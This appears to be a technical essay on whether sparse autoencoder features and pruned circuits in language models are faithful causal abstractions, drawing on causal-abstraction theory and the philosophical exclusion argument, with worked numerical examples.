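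Besides absorption, Miller and colleagues mention two reasons to doubt that SAE features are basic units. SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often learn substantially different features, and a second SAE can rebuild the first one's features from a smaller set.

The same content can also recur in successive layers. In the GPT-2 small circuit that CircuitLasso found by regression, Yin and colleagues label a "-self" feature in every layer from 8 to 12:

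| Layer | Feature number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15186 | "-self" |
| 9 | 9592 | "-self" |
| 10 | 2985 | "-self" |
| 11 | 6368 | "himself" only |
| 12 | 20726 | "-self" |

Features should recur across layers, because the residual stream carries its contents forward until some layer changes them, and each layer has its own dictionary with its own numbering. The narrower feature in layer 11 is harder to explain. If the labels are right, the layer-12 feature must get its information about "herself" from somewhere other than the layer-11 feature. But the labels may be imprecise.

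Features that recur across layers are distinct variables in a way that overlapping features within one layer are not. A program can overwrite the residual stream after layer 10 without changing what the network has already computed at layer 9, so an arrow from the layer-9 feature to the layer-10 feature can describe a real causal step, even if that step is only copying. However, treating recurring features separately risks counting one contribution several times.

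### Many descriptions of one activation

The expanded graph replaces Pythia's 512 numbers with 32,768 feature activations and an error of 512 numbers, 33,280 in all. Any original activation can therefore be described in a vast number of ways, because for any choice of feature activations, exactly one error makes the total equal the original.

Overlapping features allow this freedom even when the error is zero. Suppose we add a third feature with direction (0, 1) to the example. The activation (2, 1) then equals both 1.25 times feature 1 plus 1.25 times feature 2, and 2 times feature 1 plus 1 times feature 3. Each description has two active features, so we can't choose between them by counting active features. Infinitely many mixtures of the two descriptions use all three features. Miller and colleagues point out that this is a known problem when directions overlap heavily, because different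 sparse combinations can then produce the same vector.

The encoder assigns each activation exactly one setting of the features and error. These settings are a very small fraction of all the possible ones. When a researcher changes one feature and holds everything else fixed, the result is usually a setting the encoder would never produce.

### Reading the changed activation again

Researchers can check whether this has happened by adding up the features and the error after the intervention, running the encoder on the resulting activation, and comparing its output with the intended feature values.

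In the two-feature example, setting feature 1 to 0 gives x = (1, 1). The encoder computes fᵢ = max(0, vᵢ·x − 1). For feature 1, v₁·x is 1, so its activation is 0, as intended. For feature 2, v₂·x is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, so its activation is 0.4 instead of 1. The new reconstruction is 0.4 · (0.6, 0.8) = (0.24, 0.32), which leaves an error of (0.76, 0.68).

| | Before | Intended setting | Read again |
|---|---|---|---|
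| Feature 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Error | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.76, 0.68) |
| Activation | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| m | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The output measure m is 3 either way, because later layers receive the same vector. The explanation for why m fell by 1 differs, though. Under the intended setting, only feature 1 changed. Under the encoder's values, feature 2 also fell by 0.6, which lowered m by 1.32, and the error grew just enough to cancel that drop. Nothing in the network favours either explanation, because the network has only the vector (1, 1).

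Error nodes do worse on this test. Setting the error to zero gives x = (1.6, 0.8), the reconstruction with both features at 1. Applied to this x, the encoder gives 0.6 for both features, so even the reconstruction has an error. That error is (0.64, 0.32), which is larger than the one the researcher removed.

The mismatch for features comes from the overlap. In this example, lowering feature 1 lowers the reading of feature 2 by 0.6 times as much, as long as both stay active. If their directions were perpendicular, feature 2's reading would not change. In a real SAE, the encoder's weights are separate from the decoder's directions, so even the feature that the researcher set may not read back at its chosen value. The encoder's threshold limits how many readings change, since most features are inactive and a small change won't activate them. But features that are active together are often related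 in meaning, so they may well overlap more than a typical pair.

An arrow from feature 1 to feature 2 would not be enough to repair the graph. Setting feature 2 to 0 makes x equal to (1.4, 0.2), at which the encoder gives feature 1 a value of 0.4. The graph would therefore also need an arrow from feature 2 to feature 1, which would create a cycle.

### Exact transformations

Causal abstraction is the theory of when one causal model is a faithful, usually simpler, description of another. Its central requirement is that intervening and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, call a translation that meets it an exact transformation. In outline, for every permitted intervention i on the detailed model L,

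translate(result of L under i) = result of H under i′

where H is the other model and i′ is the intervention on H that corresponds to i. The two models must agree about what would happen under each intervention, as well as about what does happen without one.

Total cholesterol fails this test as a cause of heart disease, because raising it through LDL and raising it through HDL are the same intervention in the simpler model but have opposite effects.

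The 2017 definition counts only interventions that set variables to constants. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) also allow operations that give a variable a new equation. In a circuit of logic gates, for example, such an operation could replace a gate that checks whether its inputs are equal with one that checks whether both are on. These operations must behave like ordinary interventions in some respects, and in particular the order of two operations on different variables must not matter.

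A stricter notion, constructive abstraction, also requires each high-level variable to correspond to its own set of low-level variables. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that checks whether its first two inputs match. One hidden unit computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another max(0, x₂ − x₁). The two values are equal exactly when the inputs match. The high-level variable "the first two inputs match" corresponds to this pair of units, and no other high-level variable corresponds to either unit.

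*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) also requires, in its definition of an alignment, that the sets of low-level variables not overlap. SAE features don't meet this requirement, because every feature at a given place in the network is a function of the same 512 numbers. An exact transformation doesn't need separate sets and can show that two models agree under interventions, but, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, it doesn't show where in the detailed model each high-level variable is located.

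### From features to activations, and back

The translation from the expanded graph to the original network adds up the features and the error. If a researcher sets feature 1 to 0 in the expanded graph, the translated result is (1, 1) for an input that gives x = (2, 1) and (1, 3) for an input that gives x = (2, 3).

No constant can replace this intervention on both inputs. Rubenstein and colleagues note that an intervention which leaves no translated variable constant can't correspond to setting a variable to a value. So by the 2017 definition, the translation works only for one prompt at a time, where the researcher can overwrite the activation with (1, 1).

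Under the broader definition, the matching operation changes the activation's equation so that the activation equals x − f₁(x)·v₁ instead of x, the value from the earlier layers. This gives (1, 1) on the first input and (1, 3) on the second, as in the expanded graph. The same method works for any feature or for the error. Later layers depend only on the activation, so everything downstream agrees too.

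Setting features 1 and 2 to 0 in the expanded graph leaves only the error, (0.4, 0.2), and m = 0.8. Removing them one at a time from the network's activation, and running the encoder again in between, gives different results that depend on the order. The activation ends up at (0.76, 0.68), with m = 2.12, if feature 1 is removed first, and at (1, 0.2), with m = 1.4, if feature 2 is removed first. This violates the condition that order must not matter. To match the expanded graph, the researcher has to compute both feature activations from the original vector and subtract them together, because the activation contains no record of earlier removals.

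The requirement fails for the translation in the other direction, which takes an activation and returns the encoder's description of it. Translating (2, 1) and then setting feature 1 to 0 gives feature 2 at 1 and an error of (0.4, 0.2). The two routes can agree only if some activation has that description. Because the features and the error must add up to the activation, it could only be (1, 1), but the encoder describes (1, 1) as feature 2 at 0.4 with an error of (0.76, 0.68). Allowing the researcher to change equations doesn't help, because no activation has the required description.

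Non-perpendicular directions alone do not cause this failure. Geiger and colleagues state that a translation is exact whenever it is one-to-one, meaning every state in each model corresponds to exactly one state in the other. Suppose we keep the two directions of the example but drop the thresholds and the error. Each activation is then exactly one combination of v₁ and v₂, and (2, 1) has the coordinates 1.25 and 1.25. Setting the first to 0 gives (0.75, 1), whose coordinates are 0 and 1.25, as intended. This works despite the angle between the directions because we solve for the coordinates instead of taking dot products. With more features than dimensions, or with an error term, there is no longer a single solution.

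### What a circuit is an abstraction of

Hanna and Mueller write that circuits "can be conceptualized as a causal abstraction of the language model". But the result above indicates that the network is an abstraction of the full expanded graph, which has more variables than the network.

A published circuit leaves out most of the nodes in the full graph, which can greatly affect how well it matches the model. Hanna and Mueller applied the method of Marks and colleagues to Pythia-70M on sentences with a temporary ambiguity, such as "After the politician signed the bill", where "the bill" could be what was signed or the start of the main clause. Their two circuits have 155 and 65 features, with faithfulness scores of 0.20 and 3.48 respectively, where 1 would match the full model. They acknowledge that they haven't labelled the full mechanism, which would take many hundreds of features. The circuits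 were still enough for their purpose of identifying influential features, but they don't reproduce the model's behaviour as an exact abstraction would.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) uses the terms more strictly. It defines a circuit as a causal model whose output equals the language model's output on every input of a task. An interpretation is a simpler causal model that abstracts a circuit, with a stated limit on how far their outputs may differ. By these definitions, the full expanded graph is a circuit, but a pruned one generally is not. Sun and Toneva also stress that circuits are not unique, since changing the coordinates of a hidden variable or adding a variable that does nothing gives another circuit with the same output.

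Features can still be usefully grouped into more abstract variables. Suppose a researcher groups all the features that detect a plural subject into one variable, "the subject is plural", and shows that it behaves correctly under interventions on those features. The variable would then be an abstraction of the expanded graph, but not necessarily of the network. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that exact transformations can be chained, so the variable would also be an abstraction of the network if there were an exact transformation from the network to the expanded graph. Because that translation fails, the researcher would have to test the grouped variable on the network directly, by choosing in advance which changes to the activation count as making the subject plural.

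### Training features to be almost perpendicular

If overlap is the problem, one response is to train it away. Miller and colleagues start with a theorem about how much it can matter. In their simplified setting, the activation is a sum of features with no error, and the model finds each feature's strength by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction. They compare the output after an ideal intervention, which changes one feature and nothing else, with the output that the model would actually produce. On average over the features, the squared difference is at most

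½·‖A‖²·B + ½·‖A‖²·δ²·(d − 1)·μ

Here A is the matrix that turns feature strengths into output scores, and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. B measures how wrong the strengths are before the intervention, and δ is the size of the change. The number of features is d, and μ is the average squared dot product between two different features. In the two-feature example, (d − 1)·μ is 0.36, the square of 0.6.

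For a dictionary of Pythia's size, (d − 1)·μ is at least 63 even when the directions are spread as evenly as possible, because tens of thousands of small overlaps add up. However, the formula is only an upper limit, and it assumes an encoder without a threshold. In a real SAE, most of these small overlaps have no effect because they don't activate a feature.

Miller and colleagues took an existing SAE with 65,536 features for Gemma 2 2B and trained it further on mathematics problems, penalizing the dot products between features and allowing 20 active features per token. They then placed the SAE after layer 13 of the model's 26, froze its feature directions and adjusted the rest of the model to work with it. Because all information passes through the SAE, the finished model has no error term at that point, and an arrow from a feature to the activation describes a step that this model actually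 carries out.

The researchers tested replacing one name with another. They found 12 features for men's first names and chose 30 school mathematics problems about men. For every problem and every ordered pair of names, they switched off the original name's feature wherever it was active and added the other name's feature, for a total of 3,960 cases. Ideally, the new name would appear and the reasoning would stay the same.

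| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| New name appears in the answer | 62.2% | 74.9% |
| Share of the original text kept, in order | 0.763 | 0.773 |
| Difference in which features were active (lower is better) | 0.222 | 0.214 |

The penalty clearly helped the new name appear, and the share of correct answers did not differ significantly. The evidence that other features were left unchanged is much weaker. The last two rows improve only slightly, and two milder penalties made both worse than no penalty. For the share of text kept, the confidence intervals of the two columns overlap slightly.

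The test was also easy in an important respect. As Miller and colleagues acknowledge, a character's name has no bearing on the answer to a mathematics problem, so only spillover could have damaged the reasoning. Nobody has shown with this model that changing a quantity in the problem changes the answer in the right way. Miller and colleagues also tried adding the new feature at strengths from 10 to 500, and chose 200 because it was best at removing the old name.

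One of their examples shows that a feature's effect can be hard to predict from its label. They replaced "Mike" with a feature labelled as being about the capacity of aquariums or the number of fish in them. The model then wrote about "Aquaman" and still calculated correctly that he writes 624 pages of letters a year. The effect of the swap was as isolated as one could hope, but few people would have predicted the name from the label.

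These results apply to a model that researchers retrained around its dictionary. They suggest that future models could have features that are easier to change separately, but the features of existing models remain as entangled as before.

### Whether abstraction is too easy to show

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) raises an objection to these translations. It proves that if the translation can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, given a few conditions. The most important are that different inputs produce different activations at each layer, and that every output can be reached from some activation at each layer. Since each activation then identifies its input, a flexible enough translation can act as a lookup table, matching what the algorithm would do to an activation that makes the network do the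 same.

The experiments went further than the theorem by using networks that could not do the task. In one task, a model reads a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to continue with "Juana". The researchers trained translations between Pythia models and a simple algorithm for this task, then swapped parts of the translated activations between sentences. With a flexible translation, the model's output matched the algorithm's prediction 100 percent of the time, even in models with random, untrained weights.

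The usual reply is to allow only linear translations, which can rotate or stretch the space of activations but can't act as lookup tables. In the same experiments, linear translations came close to a perfect match only once the model had learned the task. But the restriction needs justification, because there is evidence that networks store some information non-linearly.

It may not be strict enough, either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a linear translation can join two directions that are unrelated in the network. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an activation has one entry for grammatical number, −1 for singular and +1 for plural, which determines the verb. A second entry records the subject's gender, −2 for a man and +2 for a woman, and has no effect. "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −2), and "The woman next to the counter" gives (−1, 2).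 Replacing only the part of the man's activation that lies along the diagonal, halfway between the two entries, with the same part of the woman's moves his activation by (2, 2), to (1, 0). The first entry is now positive, so the network writes "are" instead of "is".

The experiment makes it look as if gender controls the verb, although the network never uses gender. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature and report finding such features in trained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. The translations they used were linear and only slightly more flexible than rotations.

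Another reply is that a good translation should work on cases that weren't used to find it. The 2025 theorem shows only that a suitable translation exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. When the researchers tested their flexible translations on sentences with new names, the match was poor. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that we can best decide which translations to accept by considering generalisation and prediction. Sun and Toneva conclude only that the result depends on allowing every possible translation, and that anyone claiming abstraction must therefore state which translations they allow.

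The 2025 objection applies less strongly to sparse feature circuits, because researchers don't search for a dictionary that makes the network match a chosen algorithm. They train the SAE to reconstruct activations on general text, usually before they have picked a task. But even a dictionary of random directions would satisfy the translation from features to activations, because the error term makes up whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

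Parasite features, which detect one thing and promote another, are a more direct concern. They are possible in principle because an SAE's encoder and decoder have separate weights. Training discourages them, since writing back the wrong content makes the reconstruction worse, but it doesn't rule them out. Researchers can look for them by changing the words of the prompt instead of the feature. For example, a feature's activation might rise when the subject becomes a woman, and adding the feature by hand might make the verb plural. If the network normally uses that connection, it should also produce a plural verb after "The woman next to the counter". If it doesn't, the intervention has created the connection.

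## Whole components beside their own features

Sparse feature circuits split every activation they cover into features and an error term, so no attention head or MLP layer appears as a single node. Other graphs keep some components whole, sometimes because nobody has trained a dictionary for that part of the network. This is often harmless, but it causes a problem when a graph contains both a component and that component's own features, because both describe the same vector.

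### Heads as links between features

Early transcoder graphs are an example of the harmless case. Transcoders replace MLP layers and leave attention unchanged, so in 2024 Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda connected transcoder features through whole attention heads. A feature adds its direction to the residual stream at one token position, a head copies part of this to a later position, and a feature in a later layer responds. Suppose the first feature's activation is 2, the head's attention weight on that position is 0.5, and each unit of the feature's direction adds 3 to the later feature's input after the head's matrices transform it. The first feature then contributes 2 · 0.5 · 3 = 3 to the later feature's input through this head.

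The graph doesn't explain the 0.5, just as attribution graphs don't explain their frozen attention patterns. But nothing in the graph is a part of the head, so the head and the features can't conflict.

Splitting attention into features as well removes the need for whole heads as nodes. Marks and colleagues did this with SAEs on the attention outputs. These features describe what an attention layer adds to the residual stream, but one feature can combine the outputs of several heads, so the graph may not show which head was responsible.

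### Switching off layers, heads and neurons together

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, search for a circuit at several levels in one run. Their nodes are attention layers, MLP layers, attention heads and the neurons inside both kinds of layer. Each node has a mask m between 0 and 1, which mixes the node's activation on the original input with its activation on a corrupted one:

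output = m · (clean activation) + (1 − m) · (corrupted activation)

In one task, the clean prompt describes a war that started in 1950 and ended in "19", so the model should give higher probability to numbers above 50. The corrupted prompt changes 1950 to 1901, which removes the reason to favor those numbers. A node with a mask of 1 works normally, and one with a mask of 0 behaves as if the war had started in 1901.

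Training adjusts all the masks together. It rewards a circuit for matching the full model's output probabilities, for scoring the right answer above a wrong one by a set margin, and for having few active masks. For GPT-2 small, this adds only 55,465 parameters, about one for each layer, head and neuron. After training, a threshold sets every mask to 0 or 1. If a layer or head ends up at 0, Haider and colleagues also set the masks of everything inside it to 0.

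A small example shows why they need this last rule. Suppose an MLP layer has two neurons, which contribute 3 and 2 to its output on the clean input and 1 each on the corrupted input. If the first neuron's mask is 0 and the second's is 1, their contributions add up to 1 + 2 = 3. The layer passes on this 3 if its own mask is 1. If its mask is 0, it passes on the corrupted output, 2, whatever the neurons' masks are. A program could still set a neuron's mask to 1 while the layer's mask is 0, so without the rule, the final circuit could include neurons that had no way of affecting the output.

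The table shows how much of GPT-2 small the method removed on three tasks. In the names task, the model must identify who received an object. In the pronouns task, it must choose "he" or "she" to match a name. The last two rows show how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the full model's (0 is a perfect match) for this method and for edge pruning, which removes connections rather than nodes.

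| | Names | Pronouns | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers removed | 50.0% | 16.7% | 58.3% |
| Attention heads removed | 76.4% | 77.8% | 93.8% |
| MLP layers removed | 50.0% | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| Neurons removed from the first part of MLP layers | 73.6% | 91.1% | 90.9% |
| Correct answers | 95.8% | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| Distance from the full model | 0.466 | 0.337 | 0.048 |
| Distance for edge pruning | 0.169 | 0.070 | 0.044 |

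Edge pruning removed no MLP layers or MLP neurons on any of these tasks. This comparison puts edge pruning at a disadvantage, because Haider and colleagues count a node as removed only if it has lost all its connections. Edge pruning also stayed closer to the full model on every task. The smaller circuits get the answers right, but on two of the tasks they reproduce the model's probabilities much less well. The reward for a margin may contribute to this, since it pushes a circuit towards the right answer even where the model is less confident.

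The circuits differ a lot between tasks. On the years task, the method kept only 9 of the 144 heads and removed all of layers 2 to 5. On the names task, several layers kept much of their MLP but none of their attention. A graph made only of heads and whole MLP layers would show which layers matter, but not that most of the neurons in them are unnecessary.

The method also uses little enough memory to run on larger models. On GPT-2 small it used about 6 gigabytes, compared with 18 to 73 for competing methods, and it ran on Llama 3.1 8B with a single 40-gigabyte processor. On the Llama model, it removed 91 percent of the heads for the names task but only 28 percent of the MLP layers.

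The result is a list of nodes rather than a graph. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that the masks don't show which of the remaining nodes affect which others. So they never have to decide whether a layer and its neurons are separate causes of the output.

CircuitKIT, a software library for finding and testing circuits, instead keeps the two levels apart. It stores each set of scores at a single level of detail, either "node" (heads and layers) or "neuron" (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026, *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*). One of its 13 methods for finding circuits works only on whole components, while another scores neurons by default. A researcher can run both and compare the results, but has to work out separately how a layer's score relates to its neurons' scores.

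### Three places for a whole component

A graph that does put a whole component and some features together can arrange them in three ways:

```
different component:      feature of MLP 3 -> head in layer 5 -> m
downstream of its parts:  features, error  -> component       -> m
parallel to its parts:    features, error  -> m
                          component        -> m
```

If a graph contains a whole component and features of a different component, these variables can take any combination of values. A program can set a feature of MLP layer 3 to 0 and the output of an attention head in layer 5 to any vector, so the variables satisfy independent fixability. The transcoder graphs of 2024 have this structure.

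Cross-layer transcoders need more care, because a feature in layer 1 may be one of the parts that add up to layer 5's output. It then counts as one of layer 5's own features.

A component can also be downstream of its own features. In the two-copy version of the earlier example, the features and the error cause x_out, and x_out causes m. This graph is coherent, but the component and its features lie on the same path, so their effects on m are measurements of the same influence at different points.

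In the parallel arrangement, the component and its features each have an arrow to m, but no arrow connects the component to its features. Someone could easily draw this by accident if they scored heads, layers and features one at a time and put the highest-scoring ones in a single graph. The graph doesn't show that the component is tied to its parts by definition.

In the two-feature example, neither feature had any effect when x and the other parts stayed fixed. The whole, x, has no effect either when its parts stay fixed, because it can't change from (2, 1) while both features stay at 1 and the error stays at (0.4, 0.2). The tests therefore show no effect for the whole or for any of its parts, although together they account for all of m.

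### The exclusion argument

Philosophers have argued about a similar problem for decades. Suppose a person decides to raise an arm, and the arm goes up. The brain state underlying the decision is enough to cause the movement, so the decision itself seems to contribute nothing. Jaegwon Kim made the best-known version of this argument, called the exclusion argument.

The relation between the decision and the brain state is usually called supervenience. One variable supervenes on another if it can't change without a change in the other. The decision supervenes on the brain state because two people with exactly the same brain state can't have made different decisions. The brain state need not supervene on the decision, since many different brain states could underlie the same decision.

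Some philosophers hoped that defining causes by interventions would avoid the problem. In *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, Baumgartner argues that Woodward's original definitions lead to the same problem. By those definitions, X causes Y only if some possible intervention on X would change Y while the variables that aren't on a path from X to Y stay fixed. The intervention must also be independent of any cause of Y that bypasses X, because otherwise that cause might be responsible for the change in Y.

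With M for the decision, P for the brain state and B for the movement, the argument runs as follows:

1. M causes B only if there could be an intervention on M that is independent of every cause of B whose path to B doesn't include M.
2. M supervenes on P but is not identical to it, and supervenience is not a causal relation. So M and P are different variables, and neither causes the other.
3. P causes B.
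4. From 2 and 3, P affects B by a path that doesn't include M.
5. From 1 and 4, an intervention on M would have to be independent of P.
6. M can't change without a change in P, so no such intervention is possible.
7. Therefore M doesn't cause B.

Leaving P out of the graph doesn't help, because the definition of an intervention covers all causes of B, including those not in the graph.

Baumgartner doesn't believe the conclusion. He thinks scientists, rather than philosophers, should find out whether decisions cause movements, so he takes the argument as a reason to reject one of its premises. In his view, either the definitions are too strict or the decision is just the brain state.

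The argument has the even stranger result that neither an activation x nor its features can cause m. The activation supervenes on its parts because it can't change unless a feature or the error changes. But the features also supervene on x, because the encoder calculates them from x and they can't change in the unmodified network unless x does. Since m = x₁ + 2·x₂, the argument must contain a mistake.

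### Woodward's amended definition

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, argues that a variable can have effects even though it supervenes on others. Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, reconstructs the definitions this requires. An intervention variable I for X with respect to Y must now meet four conditions:

- I causes X.
- I can override the other causes of X.
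- Every path from I to Y goes through X or through a variable tied to X by supervenience or definition.
- I is independent of all causes of Y, except those on the paths just described.

The test for whether X causes Y changes in the same way. We still vary X while holding other variables fixed, but we don't hold fixed any variables related to X or Y by supervenience or definition.

Woodward argues partly from examples. Nobody would test the effect of total cholesterol by trying to change the total while holding each kind of cholesterol fixed. A researcher testing a drug doesn't try to change the dose while keeping the chemistry the same, or conclude that the drug is useless because this can't be done. *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (Woodward, 2022) again rejects the requirement that an intervention leave the lower level unchanged, because under that requirement no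 higher-level variable could have an effect.

The amended test gives a sensible result for the activation. Changing x from (2, 1) to (1, 1) lowers m from 4 to 3, regardless of how the features and the error change.

For feature 1, the amended test does not settle the earlier question of whether to hold the error fixed. The error is defined as whatever the features leave over, so one could argue that it depends on feature 1 and should be free to change.

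### Baumgartner's objections

Baumgartner grants that the amended definitions avoid the exclusion argument. He doubts that they provide any evidence that decisions have effects of their own.

Suppose the brain state P causes a nerve signal, which causes activity in the part of the brain that controls movement, which causes the movement. Compare a graph in which the decision M also has an arrow to the nerve signal with one in which M has no effects. The graphs' predictions differ only for an experiment in which M changes while P stays the same, and supervenience makes that experiment impossible. The amended definitions therefore always favour the graph with the extra arrow even though no possible experiment can distinguish the two.

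Baumgartner considers two readings of this preference. It could be a claim that variables like M always have effects when the states beneath them do, but that assumes what was in dispute. Or it could be a convention for drawing graphs. Woodward leans towards the second reading, since he holds that two graphs describe the same causal structure if no possible intervention distinguishes them. Baumgartner replies that a convention can't show that decisions have effects, and that one could just as well adopt a convention of drawing as few arrows as possible, which would leave M without any.

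He also points out that the amended definitions allow M very little independence. M directly affects only the nerve signal, and all its later effects go through the same chain as the effects of P. Philosophers who believe that the mind has causal powers of its own usually want it to have more independence than this.

Baumgartner's remaining objection is to the cholesterol comparison. He agrees that nobody needs to hold low-density cholesterol fixed when testing total cholesterol, but he thinks this is because the total is just the sum of its parts, so the two levels describe one bodily process in more or less detail. The philosophers he is arguing with say that a decision is more than a brain state. If so, the brain state might be a rival explanation for the movement, as any other separate cause would be, and the comparison gives no reason to ignore it.

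This concession matters more for networks than the objections do. A component's output is just the sum of its features and error, so it has no separate powers to establish. It is therefore not a problem if two graphs imply the same results for every possible experiment, and a convention is enough to choose between them. Oddly, the fewest-arrows convention removes the higher-level variable in the philosophers' example but favours the whole component in the two-feature example, where the whole needs one arrow to m and its parts need three.

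### Keeping the levels in separate models

In *Exclusion Excluded*, Weslake (2024) defends higher-level causes by restricting which variables can appear together. In his version of the theory, every causal model must satisfy independent fixability, so the decision and the brain state never appear in the same model. The decision can cause the movement in one model, and the brain state can cause it in another.

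This alone doesn't block Baumgartner's argument, because the original definition of an intervention also covers causes outside the model. Weslake also changes the definition so that the conditions on an intervention I on X with respect to Y apply within every permitted model that contains I, X and Y. No permitted model contains both the decision and the brain state it supervenes on, so the brain state can't disqualify an intervention on the decision.

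The word "every" is essential because, as Baumgartner shows, a rule that considered only the model a researcher has drawn would make it too easy to find causes. Suppose a hidden factor affects both I and Y, while X has no effect on Y. In a model that omits the factor, changes in X caused by I accompany changes in Y, so X looks like a cause. Weslake's rule avoids this mistake because another permitted model includes the factor.

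Weslake's main reason for the change is that an ideal experiment controls for other causes because they might be responsible for the result. A variable that can't vary separately from X isn't a competing cause in this sense. He adds that for any variable one can define others tied to it, such as the same temperature in a different unit, so nothing would cause anything if every tied variable had to stay fixed.

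He then describes a harder case, in which the lower level has two variables and only one affects the outcome. For example, suppose a researcher adds the activations of two features, A and B, that respond to plural subjects, and calls the total G. Later layers use A and ignore B. At the start, A is 1 and B is 2, so G is 3, and m equals A.

| Variables in the model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A, G and m | Hold A at 1 and raise G to 4 | B rises to 3 and m stays at 1 |
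| B, G and m | Hold B at 2 and raise G to 4 | A rises to 2 and m rises to 2 |

Both sets of variables satisfy independent fixability, because fixing one feature leaves G free to change. G has an effect only in the second model. Under the usual rule, a variable is a cause if it is a cause in at least one permitted model, so G counts as a cause of m. Weslake thinks such cases expose a weakness in the interventionist theory itself.

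A group of features can be credited with an effect that only one member produces. A graph that shows the group beside an unused member would appear to confirm the group's effect. Testing each feature individually would show which one produces it.

CircuitKIT's separate records for components and neurons fit Weslake's approach well. The approach also permits mixed graphs, as long as each component appears either whole or as its parts. For example, a researcher could show layer 3 as features and layer 5 as a single node. The approach rules out the parallel arrangement, in which layer 5 and its features are separate causes of m.

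### Loosening the tie between levels

Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, argue that separating the levels isn't enough. In their version of the exclusion argument, every model satisfies independent fixability. They assume that M causes some effect E in a model without P. Replacing M with P gives another permitted model, in which P causes E. Any intervention that changes M also changes P, so it isn't a proper intervention on M, because it has a route to E through P as well as through M.

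Gebharter and Sekatskaya disagree with Weslake about which causes an intervention has to avoid. They count a cause from any permitted model, including one that leaves out M, while Weslake counts only causes that can appear in a model together with the variables under test. The argument works only under the first rule.

Gebharter and Sekatskaya keep the broader rule and weaken supervenience instead. They suggest that the lower level might make a higher-level state more or less likely without settling it. In their example, the physical variable P has four values and the mental variable M has two:

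| Physical state | Probability of the first mental state | Probability of the second |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| p₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| p₃ | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| p₄ | 0 | 1 |

If P stays at p₂, both mental states are possible. An intervention could then switch M from one to the other without changing P, which strict supervenience forbids. They compare this with the history of ideas about causation. Philosophers once thought that a cause had to guarantee its effect, but many now accept causes that only change its probability.

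This view conflicts with the idea that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. If M can change while P stays fixed, and a movement changes as a result, P wasn't sufficient for the movement. Gebharter and Sekatskaya say we may have to choose between this idea and the view that mental states affect physical ones. Another option is to hold that mental states affect only other mental states.

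Neither choice is available for a component and its parts, because the values of the features and the error determine their sum exactly. A network also meets the requirement of sufficient causes by construction, since the numbers it stores determine all the later ones. A variable that could change without changing any of those numbers could not affect the output.

A feature labelled "plural subject" might be active on only 75 percent of sentences with plural subjects. This is an imperfect causal connection between two separate variables, because the words of the sentence cause the feature's activation. It is not a loose form of supervenience, although labels may seem to fit that probabilistic picture better.

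### When a program can set the whole separately

Step 6 of the exclusion argument depends on an experiment being impossible, but researchers can often do that experiment easily in a network. As with the residual stream, they can overwrite an MLP layer's output while leaving every neuron at its recorded value.

So an MLP layer's output doesn't supervene on its neurons in the sense the argument needs. The neurons cause the output, and an intervention can interrupt the step between them. The same is true of an attention layer whose output is the sum of its heads' outputs, if the program stores both the heads' outputs and the sum. In both cases, the graph should place the layer's output downstream of its neurons or heads.

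The two copies of the activation allow a similar experiment with SAE features. If a researcher overwrites x_out with (1, 1) and leaves the features and the error alone, m falls from 4 to 3, so the whole has an effect while its parts are fixed. Feature 1 has its usual effect of −1 when x_out is free to respond. Both x_out and feature 1 therefore count as causes under Woodward's original definitions, though only in the network with the SAE inserted.

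Putting the whole downstream also explains why the parts have no effect when the whole is fixed. If x_out stays at (2, 1), changes to the features can't reach m. The same is true of any chain of causes when a middle step is fixed. For example, a switch controls a light by changing the current through the bulb, so flipping the switch has no effect if that current is held fixed.

Groups of features or neurons are different, because the network doesn't usually store a total for the group. A program could calculate G = A + B, but changing that number would not affect later layers. The group can only be changed through its members, and the result can depend on which members change. Scaling all the members together, as Arora and colleagues did with their neuron groups, gives a definite result, but changing the total by the same amount through just one neuron could have a different effect.

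## How credit is divided among nodes at different levels

When a component and its own features lie on the same path to the output, the sum of their effects is meaningless, even if each effect is measured correctly. Dividing an output among nodes at different levels requires deciding which paths through the graph each node gets credit for.

### Total, direct and path effects

Suppose the residual stream contains a single number, r0 = 2. An MLP layer computes 0.5·r0 = 1 and adds it to the stream, which gives an output of r1 = 3.

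Setting r0 to zero and letting every downstream node respond lowers the output by 3, because the MLP layer's contribution disappears too. This is the total effect of r0. The direct effect is the change in output when every other node is held at its original value. The MLP layer then still adds 1, so the output falls by only 2. The effect along the path through the MLP layer is the change in output when only that layer receives the zero. The stream still carries 2, but the MLP layer adds nothing, so the output falls by 1.

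Marks and colleagues use the term "indirect effect" for a node's total effect in this sense. The effect is indirect only relative to the input text, which affects the output through the node.

| Node set to zero | Fall in the output |
|---|---|
| r0 | 3 |
| MLP output | 1 |
| r1 | 3 |
| Sum | 7 |

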